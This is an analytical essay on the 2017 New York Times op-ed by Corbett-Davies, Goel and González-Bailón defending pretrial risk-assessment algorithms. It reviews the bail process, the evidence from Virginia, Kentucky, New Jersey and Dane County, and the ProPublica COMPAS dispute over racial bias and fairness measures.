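# "Even Imperfect Algorithms Can Improve the Criminal Justice System": the 2017 op-ed by Corbett-Davies, Goel and González-Bailón

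## What the op-ed argued, and the dispute it entered

"Even Imperfect Algorithms Can Improve the Criminal Justice System" is an opinion article that Sam Corbett-Davies, Sharad Goel and Sandra González-Bailón published in The New York Times on 20 December 2017. It concerns bail, the decision whether an arrested person goes home or stays in jail until trial. By then a growing number of American courts were giving judges a statistical score of each defendant's risk, and reporters and scholars had alleged that the scores were racially biased. The three authors argued that even a flawed score can improve the system, because judges who decide by intuition are erratic and sometimes biased.

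### How American courts decide bail

A defendant's first chance of release usually comes within twenty-four hours of arrest, at a hearing before a judge or magistrate, according to the legal textbook chapter *Pretrial Release and Pretrial Detention*. The judge can release the defendant on only a promise to return, known as release on recognizance. The judge can also add conditions, such as staying away from an alleged victim, or demand money bail, which the defendant must pay or pledge before leaving jail. These are all forms of pretrial release. Many states also let the judge refuse release outright for some serious charges.

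Judges ordinarily weigh the risk that a defendant will miss a court date and the risk that he or she will commit a new crime before the case ends. Some states, including New York, direct judges to consider only the first risk, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), a report on a field trial of one risk score. Since no court has yet found these defendants guilty, the general view is that only a sufficiently high risk justifies jail.

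In practice, hearings rarely last more than a few minutes, and appointed lawyers have met their clients only shortly beforehand, according to a Human Rights Watch (2018) guide to the system. The median bail in California in 2015 was $50,000. Few people can pay that much, so many turn to a bail bondsman, who pledges the full amount for a fee of 8 to 10 percent and keeps the fee even if the prosecutor drops the case. Those who cannot raise the fee stay in jail, where they may lose a job or a home, and pleading guilty is often the fastest way out.

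### What a risk assessment instrument does

A risk assessment instrument is a statistical tool that scores how likely a defendant is to miss court or be arrested again. In a simplified example from Human Rights Watch, 100 past defendants each had two misdemeanor convictions and three traffic violations, and 10 of them missed a court date. A tool using only this information would give the next defendant with that record a 10 percent risk of missing court.

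Real instruments use more facts and weight them. The Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, is one of the best known, and its scoring rules are public. According to *How the PSA Works*, from APPR, a project that promotes pretrial reform, staff enter nine facts, including the defendant's age, any pending charge, past convictions, past failures to appear and whether the current charge is violent. Each fact earns points. Four facts count toward a score for missed court dates and seven toward a score for new arrests, both on a scale from 1 to 6. A third total determines only whether a "violence flag" is present or absent. A local policy table then matches the scores to conditions of release.

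Most of these tools are therefore simpler than the word "algorithm" suggests. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed the research and found that most instruments in use come from older statistical methods, not machine learning. The PSA's designers appear to have fitted an ordinary regression and rounded the weights to whole numbers to make scoring easier.

The op-ed's title calls algorithms "imperfect", and studies of pretrial instruments indicate how imperfect they are. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that studies of six such instruments found values between 0.64 and 0.73 for the area under the curve, a standard measure of predictive power. If one released defendant later missed court or faced a new arrest and another did neither, the instrument would give the first the higher score roughly 64 to 73 times in 100, compared with 50 for a coin toss.

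The judge receives the score as advice. A California Courts handout, *The Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*, states that a judge will always make the final decision. Green's *The False Promise of Risk Assessments* (2020) reports that by 2017 a quarter of Americans lived in a jurisdiction that used a pretrial instrument, up from a tenth four years earlier.

### The quarrel over the scores

The attack on these tools began in May 2016, when the news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a commercial tool used in Broward County, Florida, wrongly rated black defendants as high risk more often than white ones. Soon afterwards, the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the use of COMPAS in sentencing. Green (2018), in *"Fair" Risk Assessments*, says these two events shaped the whole later debate, in which one side hoped that better information would make judges more accurate and less biased, and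 the other feared that the information itself was racially biased.

Critics also objected to secrecy. In the same month as the op-ed, Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Interventions over Predictions* that defendants usually learned their scores but had no right to see how they were calculated.

Many reformers wanted to abolish money bail and needed something to replace it, so opponents of risk scores could end up siding with supporters of cash bail. In 2017 Senators Kamala Harris, a Democrat, and Rand Paul, a Republican, proposed federal money for states that replaced money bail with risk assessment. That year several criminal defense organizations declared that concerns about racial bias should guide how courts use the tools but not deter courts from using them.

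Goel and Corbett-Davies had already entered this dispute earlier in 2017, when they and their colleagues published a technical paper on the fairness of such algorithms. Goel was an assistant professor of management science and engineering at Stanford University, and Corbett-Davies was a doctoral student in computer science there, with Goel among his supervisors. *Identifying bias in human and machine decisions* (Corbett-Davies, 2018), his dissertation, sets out statistical flaws in popular tests for discrimination by people and finds some of the same flaws in tests for bias in algorithms. González-Bailón, the third author, was a sociologist by training and an assistant professor at the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg School for Communication.

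### The argument, step by step

The op-ed's subtitle was "A Way to Combat the Capricious and Biased Nature of Human Decisions", according to González-Bailón's curriculum vitae (2024). A week after publication, the criminal justice blog Grits for Breakfast quoted the central passages with approval. The authors maintained that algorithms remain "powerful tools for combating the capricious and biased nature of human decisions" despite the charge of discrimination.

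The op-ed's argument starts with judges who decide without a risk score. According to excerpts in Grits for Breakfast's *In defense of using risk assessments at bail hearings* (2017), the authors wrote that judges rely on intuition and personal preference in a hasty process, and that the strictest judges in New York City were more than twice as likely to demand bail as the most lenient. Eleven months later, the essay *Designing Equitable Algorithms for Criminal Justice Reform* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) made the same point and credited it to research by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. Cases in that research were assigned to judges at random, so the strict judges had not simply been given worse defendants.

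This is good evidence of caprice but weaker evidence of error, because two judges can rank defendants identically and still set different thresholds for jailing them if one is more concerned about missed court dates and the other about needless jailing. It is not evidence of prejudice, so support for the word "biased" has to come from elsewhere, such as the experiments with invented case files that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, some of which found judges and jurors biased against people outside their own group.

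Two defendants with the same recorded facts get the same score whichever courtroom they enter. Corbett-Davies, Goel and González-Bailón credited algorithms with bringing "a measure of consistency and evenhandedness" to a process in which judges still exercise discretion. But that discretion limits the consistency, since every departure by a judge lets some of the old variation back in. Consistency is also worth little by itself, since a court that jailed everyone born on an odd date would be perfectly consistent. The argument therefore also needs scores that predict well. In their 2018 essay, Corbett-Davies and Goel asserted that algorithms are better than judges at picking out the risky defendants, "at least in theory".

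Corbett-Davies, Goel and González-Bailón cited a randomized experiment in Virginia and New Jersey's statewide reform of 2017 as cases in which courts held fewer people before trial and crime did not rise. Much of their argument depends on these cases, because they are its evidence about real judges who were given risk scores.

The fourth step is a reply to ProPublica. The authors attributed the racial differences in Broward County, and in the country at large, to "broader societal inequalities" rather than biased algorithms. They called it "misleading and counterproductive" to blame an algorithm for uncovering real statistical patterns, and added that ignoring the patterns would leave the underlying disparities unchanged. This step defends the case for algorithms, because if scores introduced a racial bias that judges did not have, the comparison could favor judges.

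It does not quite rule out that danger, however. Even if the gap in scores comes entirely from unequal social conditions, a court could still widen the gap in jailing by relying on the scores more heavily than its judges had relied on their own guesses. The authors needed to compare racial gaps with and without the tool, which is a separate matter from where the gap comes from. The legal scholar Mayson supplies part of what is missing in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), arguing that any prediction from the past, including a judge's hunch, carries past inequality forward. Unaided judges therefore can't be assumed to be a neutral baseline, but this leaves open whether judges or the tool do more damage.

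The authors ended by cautioning that algorithms "are not a panacea for past and present discrimination" and cannot replace sound policy, which requires human choices. According to the 2018 essay, even a perfect forecast of who will miss court would not show that the court should demand money from those people. Text-message reminders, transport vouchers or electronic monitoring might serve everyone better.

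### The present system as the standard

The op-ed's claim is comparative, as its title suggests. Stated as a rule, a court should adopt a score if its judges decide better with it than without it, measured against the goals that the law sets for bail. To refute this, a critic who finds a flaw in an algorithm must also show that the flaw is worse than what judges already do, or that judges with scores do no better than before. Likewise, evidence of judges' failings does not establish that a particular algorithm would correct them.

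Adam Neufeld, a senior fellow at Georgetown University, had applied the same test two months earlier in *In Defense of Risk-Assessment Tools*, a commentary for The Marshall Project, a news outlet that covers criminal justice. He wrote that an algorithm should be compared with "the very imperfect status quo" and not just with an ideal. He also gave a reason other than prejudice for judges' poor predictions. Bail judges make the same kind of decision repeatedly but don't have time to record each one, track how it turned out and work out which facts about the defendant mattered, whereas statisticians can do this with court data.

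Neufeld was the more cautious advocate. He called the studies in favor of the tools preliminary. He warned that some instruments only turn somebody's intuition into a scorecard, with no data behind it, and that some show racial disparities because of biased past data or because they count income or neighborhood against a defendant. He wanted jurisdictions to improve those instruments or stop using them, which is quite different from telling critics not to blame the algorithm. He also wanted each jurisdiction to decide, before buying a tool, how the harm of a skipped trial compares with the harm of jailing a harmless person for several weeks. That order seems right, because nobody can judge whether a tool is "better than the status quo" without first deciding how to weigh those two harms.

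A claim that algorithms do better than judges needs more evidence than it first appears to. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate three questions: how well an instrument predicts, whether it predicts better than judges do, and how its advice affects their decisions. An instrument can have predictive power and still do no better than the judges, or it can predict better than they do and change nothing because they ignore it. Judges in Cook County, Illinois, departed from their instrument's advice 85 percent of the time, as Green notes in the 2020 paper, and released far fewer people than it recommended.

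The middle question is especially hard to answer. Court records can't show how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, so nobody can simply count a strict judge's mistakes. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledged in their essay that the last question is also hard, because courts often introduce scores together with other changes, such as limits on money bail, and the effects are difficult to separate.

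Some objections fall outside the comparison. Human Rights Watch holds that a judge should jail someone before trial only after a full hearing, on concrete evidence of a specific danger, and that the defendant must be able to contest that evidence. It does not accept a statistical forecast as such evidence. Barabas and colleagues object to treating risk as a fixed quantity to forecast. They would instead use data to find out what drives crime and which interventions lower a person's risk. Green objects that arguing over how to pick the dangerous defendants concedes that courts may jail people for being dangerous. The Supreme Court accepted that practice only in 1987, in *United States v. Salerno*, over a dissent that called it incompatible with fundamental rights.

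Corbett-Davies, Goel and González-Bailón could have partly answered this objection by pointing out that an unaided judge who jails a defendant as a flight risk is also acting on a prediction, and a less disciplined one. The objection therefore applies to both sides of their comparison. But that reply works only if unaided judges and algorithms are the only two options. New York later ended the use of money as a condition of release for 90 percent of arrests, according to APPR's *Pretrial Justice Essentials*. Courts there no longer have to choose between a judge's hunch and an algorithm's score as grounds for demanding cash from those defendants.

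## The evidence that algorithms improve on judges

Two studies support the op-ed's complaint that judges are erratic. *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions* (Jung, Concannon and colleagues, 2017), which Goel co-wrote, covers 165,000 nonviolent cases from one large city, where some judges released more than 90 percent of defendants without bail and others released only half. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. A magistrate ruled the same way on two similar cases 76 percent of the time. Two different magistrates did so only about 55 percent of the time, which is close to chance.

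Gaps like these could still come from different attitudes to risk rather than from mistakes. The MIT economist Ashesh Rambachan designed a test to distinguish the two and applied it to 758,027 pretrial decisions in New York City. The test looks for decisions that a judge who predicted the risks correctly could not justify by any consistent weighing of the harms. Courthouse News reported that at least 20 percent of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting who would miss court. Some of the other judges may have made such mistakes without the test detecting them. Rambachan also cautioned that replacing judges with an algorithm would have "ambiguous effects", depending on what the policymaker wants.

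### Judges against a checklist

The New York City study by Kleinberg and colleagues is the best-known attempt to measure what better predictions could achieve. According to Manchanda and colleagues' summary of the study, machine learning predicted missed court dates better than judges did and could reduce both jailing and racial disparities.

Jung and colleagues tried a much cruder rule, which a judge could apply without a computer. It uses only the defendant's age and number of past missed court dates. Defendants aged 18 to 20 get 8 points, and the points fall with age to zero at 51. One missed date adds 6 points, two add 8, three add 9, and four or more add 10. Anyone with 10 points or fewer is released without bail. A 22-year-old with one missed date has 12 points and would have to post bail, while a 40-year-old with two missed dates has 10 and would be released without it.

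The judges in the data released 69 percent of defendants without bail, and 13.3 percent of all defendants later missed court. The researchers estimated that under the rule 84 percent would go home without bail and 13.6 percent would miss court. The share facing bail would fall by about half, from 31 to 16 percent, with almost no change in attendance. A machine learning model that used 64 pieces of information did hardly any better than the rule. The judges did worse partly because their decisions were only loosely related to the risk of missing court. They released young defendants with four or more missed court dates about as often as older defendants with one.

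These are only estimates, because court records don't show how people who faced bail would have behaved without it. Jung and colleagues used the real outcome when the rule and the judge agreed, and otherwise used a prediction from a statistical model, based on defendants with similar records.

That guess is fair only if the judge knew nothing important that the records omit. A judge might demand bail because a defendant's behavior at the hearing suggested he would flee, and the model would then underestimate his risk. Jung and colleagues tested how strong such hidden information would have to be to change their result, repeated the analysis for each judge, and concluded that the result held. But it applies to a court where every judge follows the rule in every case, and none of the courts discussed here use scores that way.

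### Lay people against COMPAS

In 2018 the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid cast doubt on whether the tools predict especially well. They paid 400 people online to read short descriptions of real defendants from Broward County and say whether each would commit another crime within two years. The descriptions gave only sex, age, current charge and the numbers of adult and juvenile offenses. The participants were right 62 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for COMPAS.

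Goel and three colleagues replied in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung et al., 2020). They repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result, but suspected that the original design had overstated human accuracy, because participants saw only the most useful facts and learned after each answer whether they had been right. Judges see a great deal of irrelevant material and often never find out whether their predictions were right. So the researchers ran new versions with 645 participants, in which some got no feedback and some saw roughly ten more facts, such as employment and drinking problems.

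At predicting arrests for violent crime, COMPAS was right 89 percent of the time, and participants without feedback were right 60 percent of the time. This comparison overstates COMPAS's advantage, because only 11 percent of those defendants were rearrested for violence, so always predicting "no" would also have been right about 89 percent of the time. Ranking defendants by risk is a fairer test. In one set of cases with the longer descriptions, the half of the defendants whom participants thought riskiest included 58 percent of those who later returned to prison or jail. A randomly chosen half would have included about 50 percent, and the half ranked riskiest by the LSI-R, an older risk questionnaire, included 74 percent.

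This reply answers Dressel and Farid well, but it supports the op-ed only indirectly, since the algorithms outperformed online workers, not judges. With the short descriptions, people generally ranked defendants about as well as the statistical tools did. An algorithm's advantage therefore seems to depend on how much information there is to sort through and on whether the human learns from mistakes.

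### The Virginia trial

Corbett-Davies, Goel and González-Bailón drew on evidence from Virginia about working judges. For *Risk-Based Pretrial Release Recommendation and Supervision Guidelines*, Danner, VanNostrand and Spruance (2015) randomly assigned the state's 29 pretrial services agencies to four groups. These agencies interview defendants, advise judges on release and supervise some of the people released. One group carried on as before. A second received the Praxis and training in its use, a third received training in a new style of supervision, and a fourth received both. The new procedures ran for a year from July 2013.

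All 29 agencies already used the state's risk assessment instrument, which puts defendants into five risk levels. Officers saw the risk level but had no guidance on what to recommend. The trial tested the addition of the Praxis, a grid that turns the risk level and the charge into a recommendation, together with training and site visits. It therefore did not compare using an algorithm with using none. The grid favors release for defendants at the two lowest risk levels whatever the charge, apart from a few excluded crimes such as murder. At the middle level, it favors release unless the charge involves violence or a firearm.

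Officers with the Praxis grid recommended release without secured (money) bail in 37.6 percent of cases, compared with 23.9 percent for officers without it. They followed the grid about 80 percent of the time, and when they departed from it, they were nearly always stricter. Judges then released 14.5 percent of defendants in the Praxis groups (1,610 of 11,067) at first appearance without secured bail, compared with 8.9 percent in the other groups (1,374 of 15,375).

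Judges released 8.9 percent of defendants without the Praxis and 14.5 percent with it, an increase of 63 percent. Corbett-Davies, Goel and González-Bailón wrote in the op-ed that judges had released "nearly twice as many" defendants. The 2018 essay put the increase at 60 percent, which is closer. The larger claim appears to come from reading an odds ratio as a ratio of rates. With the Praxis, judges released 1,610 people and did not release 9,457, so the odds of release were 0.170. Without it, they released 1,374 and did not release 14,001, so the odds were 0.098. The ratio of these odds is 1.73, while the ratio of the rates is 1.63. Danner and colleagues adjusted the odds ratio for risk level, charge, race, sex and age and got 1.89, which they described as release "1.9 times more often". Applied to the 8.9 percent rate, even the adjusted odds ratio implies a rise to about 15.7 percent, or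 75 percent more.

The absolute gain was 5.6 percentage points, and more than 85 percent of the defendants in the Praxis groups still were not released on those terms at first appearance. Some of them could have paid bail later, so that figure does not measure how many people stayed in jail until trial.

The report also overstates how certain its statistical results are. The researchers randomized agencies, but in their published models they treated each defendant as a separate observation and included no term for the agency. Cases from one agency share the same officers and judges, so the 26,442 decisions provide much less information than the same number of independent cases would. If only 5 percent of the variation in release lay between agencies, the standard correction would shrink the sample to the equivalent of fewer than 600 independent cases, and the difference in release rates would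 be of borderline statistical significance.

Another weakness is that the judge's decision is missing for about a quarter of cases in the groups without the Praxis but only 9 percent of cases with it. For the difference in release rates to disappear, judges would have had to release about 31 percent of the defendants in the missing non-Praxis cases, more than three times the rate in the recorded ones. That seems unlikely, though a smaller distortion is quite possible. VanNostrand's firm had also helped the state develop the Praxis before she helped evaluate it.

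The evidence on safety is weaker. Among defendants under an agency's supervision, the odds of missing court were 21 percent lower in the Praxis groups and the odds of a new arrest were 20 percent lower. Here the reductions in odds are close to the reductions in rates, because only 4.0 percent of supervised defendants missed court and 5.5 percent were arrested again. But these results leave out everyone released without supervision, and the Praxis also changed who got supervision and how much. They also come from the same kind of model, which doesn't adjust for differences between agencies. The results show no sign that crime rose, but they can't establish that releasing more people was harmless across the whole group.

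### New Jersey and Kentucky

The op-ed's other example was New Jersey, where the number of people in jail awaiting trial reportedly fell 16 percent after the 2017 reform. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) confirm the decline, writing nearly two years into the reform that the state's jail populations had "plummeted". It is unclear how much of the fall was due to the risk scores, because New Jersey introduced them as one part of a broad bail reform law. Stevenson and Doleac also point to politics, since New Jersey's governor appoints its judges and both governors of the period championed the reform. Comparing the state before and after 2017 can't separate the effects of these causes, so New Jersey provides only weak evidence for algorithms, though it is good evidence for bail reform.

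Kentucky's experience was much less encouraging. A 2011 law made risk assessment mandatory there and told judges to release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without secured bail unless they had a reason not to. If judges had always complied, the release rate for these defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points. According to Stevenson and Doleac, it rose from 63 to 67 percent, and within a couple of years it had fallen below its starting level. The typical judge overruled the default for about two-thirds of the defendants it covered. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that elections may explain this, because voters punish a judge for releasing someone who commits a crime but rarely notice when a harmless person is kept in jail.

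Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, separates the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the risk prediction. Kentucky judges were already receiving risk levels when, in June 2011, cases below a certain score began to carry a recommendation against money bail. The judges got no new information about risk. Albright compared those cases with high-risk ones, which got no such recommendation, before and after the change. The recommendation raised the share of decisions without money bail by 10 to 15 percentage points, an increase of about half.

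This is compatible with the small rise in releases, since some defendants who no longer had to pay would otherwise have paid and gone home. Albright's explanation is that the recommendations gave judges political cover. If a released defendant commits a violent crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can share the blame with the legislature that wrote it. Black defendants gained less than white defendants with the same scores, mainly because judges in areas with more black defendants responded less.

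Virginia fits the same pattern. Its officers already had the risk levels, and their recommendations changed when they received a grid. Both cases suggest that how a court instructs its judges can matter more than how accurate the forecast is. An official policy in favor of release may have been the main cause of Virginia's results, which Corbett-Davies, Goel and González-Bailón presented as a success for algorithms.

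### The Dane County trial

The most direct test of the op-ed's claim was in Dane County, Wisconsin. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court staff gave the judicial officer the PSA's scores and a recommendation in even-numbered cases and withheld them in odd-numbered ones. Unlike Virginia's trial, it compared hearings with a score to hearings without one. First-year data in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* suggested little overall effect.

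The final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), found that the scores changed decisions. Among defendants with the second-highest score for new crime, 45 percent were released on a signed promise when the score was available and 58 percent when it was not. But 28 percent of defendants were accused of a new crime with the PSA and 27 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

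Danser and colleagues tentatively offer two explanations. One is that the PSA may have sorted people poorly in Dane County, where defendants with high scores missed court only modestly more often than those with low scores. That problem may be local, because the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *Virginia Pretrial Data Project* (2025) applied the PSA's formula to people charged in Virginia from 2021 to 2023 and found that, among those released, missed court dates and new arrests rose with the score.

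The other explanation is that money bail rarely affects what defendants do. The researchers estimate that it changed the behavior of only about 5 percent of defendants, and that the rest would have acted the same way whatever the judge decided. If so, even an excellent forecast could not have reduced crime or missed court dates much by helping judges set bail. Such a forecast could still have spared people from paying bail or sitting in jail, but the number of days in jail did not fall.

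Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used interim data from the same trial to ask whether the advice made the judge more accurate. Random assignment let them work around the missing outcomes, because the two groups should contain the same proportion of harmless people. If the judge released more of these people in one group, he or she must have demanded bail from fewer of them in that group. The researchers could therefore calculate the difference in error rates without knowing either rate.

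That difference was about zero. The judge disagreed with the PSA's recommendation in roughly 30 percent of cases and demanded money bail from about a quarter of defendants whether or not the recommendation was available. Following the recommendations automatically would have meant demanding bail from more than a third of defendants. It would also have produced more errors than the judge made, mostly by requiring bail from people who would have behaved without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues published the work in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025.

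This result is serious evidence against the op-ed, but it is less damaging to algorithms in general than it appears. A recommendation combines a forecast with a local policy about how much risk to accept. If the policy is strict, the recommendation will flag many harmless people even when the forecast ranks defendants well. A county could keep the score and relax the policy. The result also comes from only one county and one instrument. *Triage Score* (2026) uses another randomized trial of the PSA, in Utah, to work out how to improve the instrument.

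### What happens when judges overrule the algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large mid-Atlantic city where judges often overrule a long-established risk tool. For each judge, they estimated how many released defendants would have missed court or been arrested again if the algorithm had chosen whom to release. They kept the number of releases the same so that the judge's strictness would not affect the comparison. Cases reached judges more or less at random, so the researchers could use the outcomes of people whom lenient judges released to help estimate the risk of people whom strict judges jailed.

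On average, overruling the algorithm raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 percent could have done better by choosing at random which recommendations to overrule. These judges gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an out-of-state address. They also became more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for serious violence while on release.

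This finding is much more favorable to algorithms than the one from Dane County. Some of the contrast may come from differences in the judges, the tool or the method. Angelova and colleagues compared choices at equal release rates, whereas the Dane County team took the PSA's stricter recommendations as they stood. Neither result favors the arrangement the op-ed defended, in which a judge sees a score but can ignore it. The score did not make the Dane County judge more accurate, and being free to ignore it made most judges in the mid-Atlantic city less accurate.

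The remaining 10 percent of judges beat the algorithm when they overruled it. They were no more experienced than their colleagues, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and what a defendant could afford, none of which the algorithm considered. The weaker judges gave more weight to demographic facts, including race. Requiring every judge to follow the algorithm would improve most decisions in that city but worsen those of its best judges.

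## The answer to the charge of racial bias

A tool can predict well and still treat one group unfairly, and ProPublica had accused COMPAS of treating black defendants that way.

### What ProPublica found in Broward County

COMPAS has a questionnaire of 137 items, none about race, and rates each defendant's risk from 1 to 10. For ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, reporters obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in 2013 and 2014 and checked who faced new charges within two years. ProPublica's account of its method, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, counts every score of 5 or more as "higher risk", which includes medium scores as well as high ones.

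| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, rated higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| No new arrest, rated low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| New arrest, rated higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |
| New arrest, rated low risk | 532 | 461 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| New arrests among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

The false positive rate, the share of people with no new arrest whom COMPAS had rated higher risk, was almost twice as high for black defendants as for white defendants. COMPAS made the opposite mistake more often with white defendants, giving a low rating to 48 percent of those who did have a new arrest, compared with 28 percent of black defendants who did.

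Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, pointed to the last row of the table, where a higher-risk rating is about equally reliable for both groups. This measure is easy to confuse with the error rate among defendants who had no new arrest. In its published reply to the company, ProPublica wrote that "45 percent of black, higher risk defendants were misclassified". The table gives 37 percent for that group and 41 percent for white defendants with the same rating. ProPublica's figure is the share of black defendants with no new arrest who had been rated higher risk.

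*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identified a processing error that had raised the overall rate of new arrests in the data from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. The error also affects the last row of the table, but it hardly changes the false positive rates. It therefore does not explain the gap in those rates, and the dispute is about what the gap means.

The op-ed, as quoted by Grits for Breakfast, blamed "broader societal inequalities" rather than the algorithm. The statistical reasoning for this comes from the 2018 essay and two technical papers.

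### Why unequal false positive rates need not mean a biased score

In a hypothetical county, every defendant has either a 60 percent or a 20 percent chance of being rearrested, and a tool identifies each person's risk correctly. Its scores are calibrated, meaning people with the same score are rearrested at the same rate, whatever their group. Group A has 60 high-risk and 40 low-risk people, while Group B has 30 high-risk and 70 low-risk people.

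| | Group A | Group B | Group A after 60 more arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with a 60% risk | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| People with a 20% risk | 40 | 70 | 100 |
| High-risk people with no new arrest | 24 | 12 | 24 |
| All people with no new arrest | 56 | 68 | 104 |
| False positive rate | 43% | 18% | 23% |

The tool makes no distinction between the groups, yet the false positive rate is more than twice as high in group A. The groups' base rates differ, meaning that 44 percent of everyone in group A will have a new arrest, compared with 32 percent in group B.

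Now suppose the police crack down on minor offenses and arrest 60 more low-risk people from group A. Forty-eight of them will not be arrested again, so they are added to the denominator of the false positive rate, which falls to 23 percent. The tool now looks much fairer by ProPublica's measure, but nobody is treated better, and 60 more people have been arrested. Corbett-Davies and Goel made this point in a sentence of their essay. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) makes it more fully, using the policing of low-level drug crime as the example.

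Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) showed that the conflict is general. A group's false positive rate is the product of three numbers: the odds of a new arrest in that group, the number of wrong higher-risk ratings for each correct one, and the share of people with a new arrest whom the tool rated higher risk. For black defendants in Broward County, the rate is 1.06 × 0.59 × 0.72, or 0.45. For white defendants, it is 0.65 × 0.69 × 0.52, or 0.23. Even if the second and third numbers were the same for both groups, the false positive rates would differ, because the first number depends only on the base rate, which is higher for black defendants.

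As expected, the same pattern appears with other tools elsewhere. The Center for Court Innovation's *Beyond The Algorithm* (2019) describes a tool that researchers built on New York City data and never used in court. Its overall accuracy was similar across racial groups, but it was more likely to mistakenly rate black defendants as high risk.

ProPublica had tried to rule out explanations other than racial bias. After adjusting for past crimes, age, sex, the seriousness of the charge and whether the person was arrested again, it found that black defendants were 45 percent more likely to get a higher score. But the adjustment used only three age bands and a simple count of past offenses, so it could have missed differences in risk that the score reflects. It also compared people by whether they were later arrested, as a false positive rate does, so differences in base rates affect it in the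 same way.

### One threshold for everyone

If equal false positive rates are the wrong test, a court needs another one. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) derived one in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* by weighing harms. Let the benefit of preventing one violent crime be 1 and the harm of jailing one person be *c*. Jailing someone whose risk is *p* then has a net benefit of *p* − *c*, which is positive only when *p* is greater than *c*. A county willing to jail four people to prevent one violent crime has a *c* of 0.25 and should jail everyone whose risk is above 25 percent. Race does not enter the calculation, so the threshold is the same for everyone.

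A county that insists on equal false positive rates has to set different risk thresholds for black and white defendants. In the Broward data, according to *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, the least harmful way to equalize the rates would be to raise the threshold to 31 percent for black defendants and lower it to 17 percent for white ones. (The paper swaps the two numbers, but its discussion makes clear that white defendants would face the stricter standard.) A white defendant with a 20 percent risk would go to jail, while a black defendant with a 30 percent risk would be released. American courts would probably apply their strictest form of constitutional review to such a rule.

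Corbett-Davies and colleagues used records of 3,377 Broward defendants to estimate the effect of equalizing false positive rates. They built their own model of the risk of an arrest for violent crime, left race out of it, and set a single threshold that would jail the riskiest 30 percent. Equalizing the false positive rates while jailing the same number of people would raise violent crime by released defendants by about 7 percent, and 14 percent of those in jail would be people whom the single threshold would release. But the single threshold would jail 40 percent of black defendants and 18 percent of white ones. Even among people with no new arrest for violence, it would jail 32 percent of black defendants and 14 percent of white ones.

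A court could also equalize false positive rates by making the predictions worse. Corbett-Davies and Goel did this by averaging the scores of low-risk and high-risk black defendants. The rates matched only once the scores for black defendants were barely better than chance, with an area under the curve of 0.57 instead of 0.76. The black defendants jailed under these scores were, in the paper's word, "unlucky" rather than the riskiest.

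These results make a convincing case against legally requiring equal false positive rates. The case for a single threshold is weaker, because it assumes that jailing one defendant does as much harm as jailing another. Both papers mention exceptions, such as a parent who is the only person caring for a child. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* also says that jailing a black defendant might, hypothetically, do more social harm than jailing a white one. If it does, *c* is higher for black defendants, and the same formula gives a different threshold for each group.

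### What calibration cannot show

COMPAS passes Northpointe's preferred test, calibration, which requires that defendants with the same score reoffend at about the same rate whatever their race. Corbett-Davies and colleagues found that 61 percent of black defendants and 60 percent of white defendants with a score of 7 were arrested again. But they also explain in the same paper why passing this test is not enough to show that a tool is fair. If 20 percent of each race in a county will reoffend, a court that wants to release every white defendant could jail anyone with a risk score above 30 percent and use a tool that ignores the information available about white defendants. The tool would give every white defendant a risk of 20 percent, while sorting black defendants into risks of 10, 20 and 40 percent. The scores would be calibrated and the threshold would be the same for both races, but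 the court would jail only black defendants.

The paper concludes that nobody can tell from scores and outcomes alone whether a tool's scores are honest estimates of risk, and that someone has to inspect the algorithm itself. ProPublica could not do that with COMPAS because Northpointe kept its calculations secret. The op-ed therefore goes further than its authors' own research when it states flatly that biased algorithms are not the cause. They did have some indirect evidence for this, because the model they built without race, and without any motive to discriminate, produced a racial gap of about the same size.

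Design choices can still widen the gap. Jabri (2019), in *Predictive Power at What Cost*, examined Broward cases from 2013 to 2016 and found that data about a defendant's neighborhood barely improved the predictions but substantially widened the racial gaps in scores and false positive rates, to the disadvantage of black defendants. A designer who includes such data is responsible for that choice, even though social inequality explains why neighborhoods differ.

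### Two flaws the authors concede

In their 2018 essay, Corbett-Davies and Goel named two real sources of bias. One is that courts want to predict crime but can only observe arrests. Black people are in some cases more likely to be arrested than white people who commit the same offense, especially for minor drug crimes, so a tool that predicts drug arrests will overstate Black people's risk of offending.

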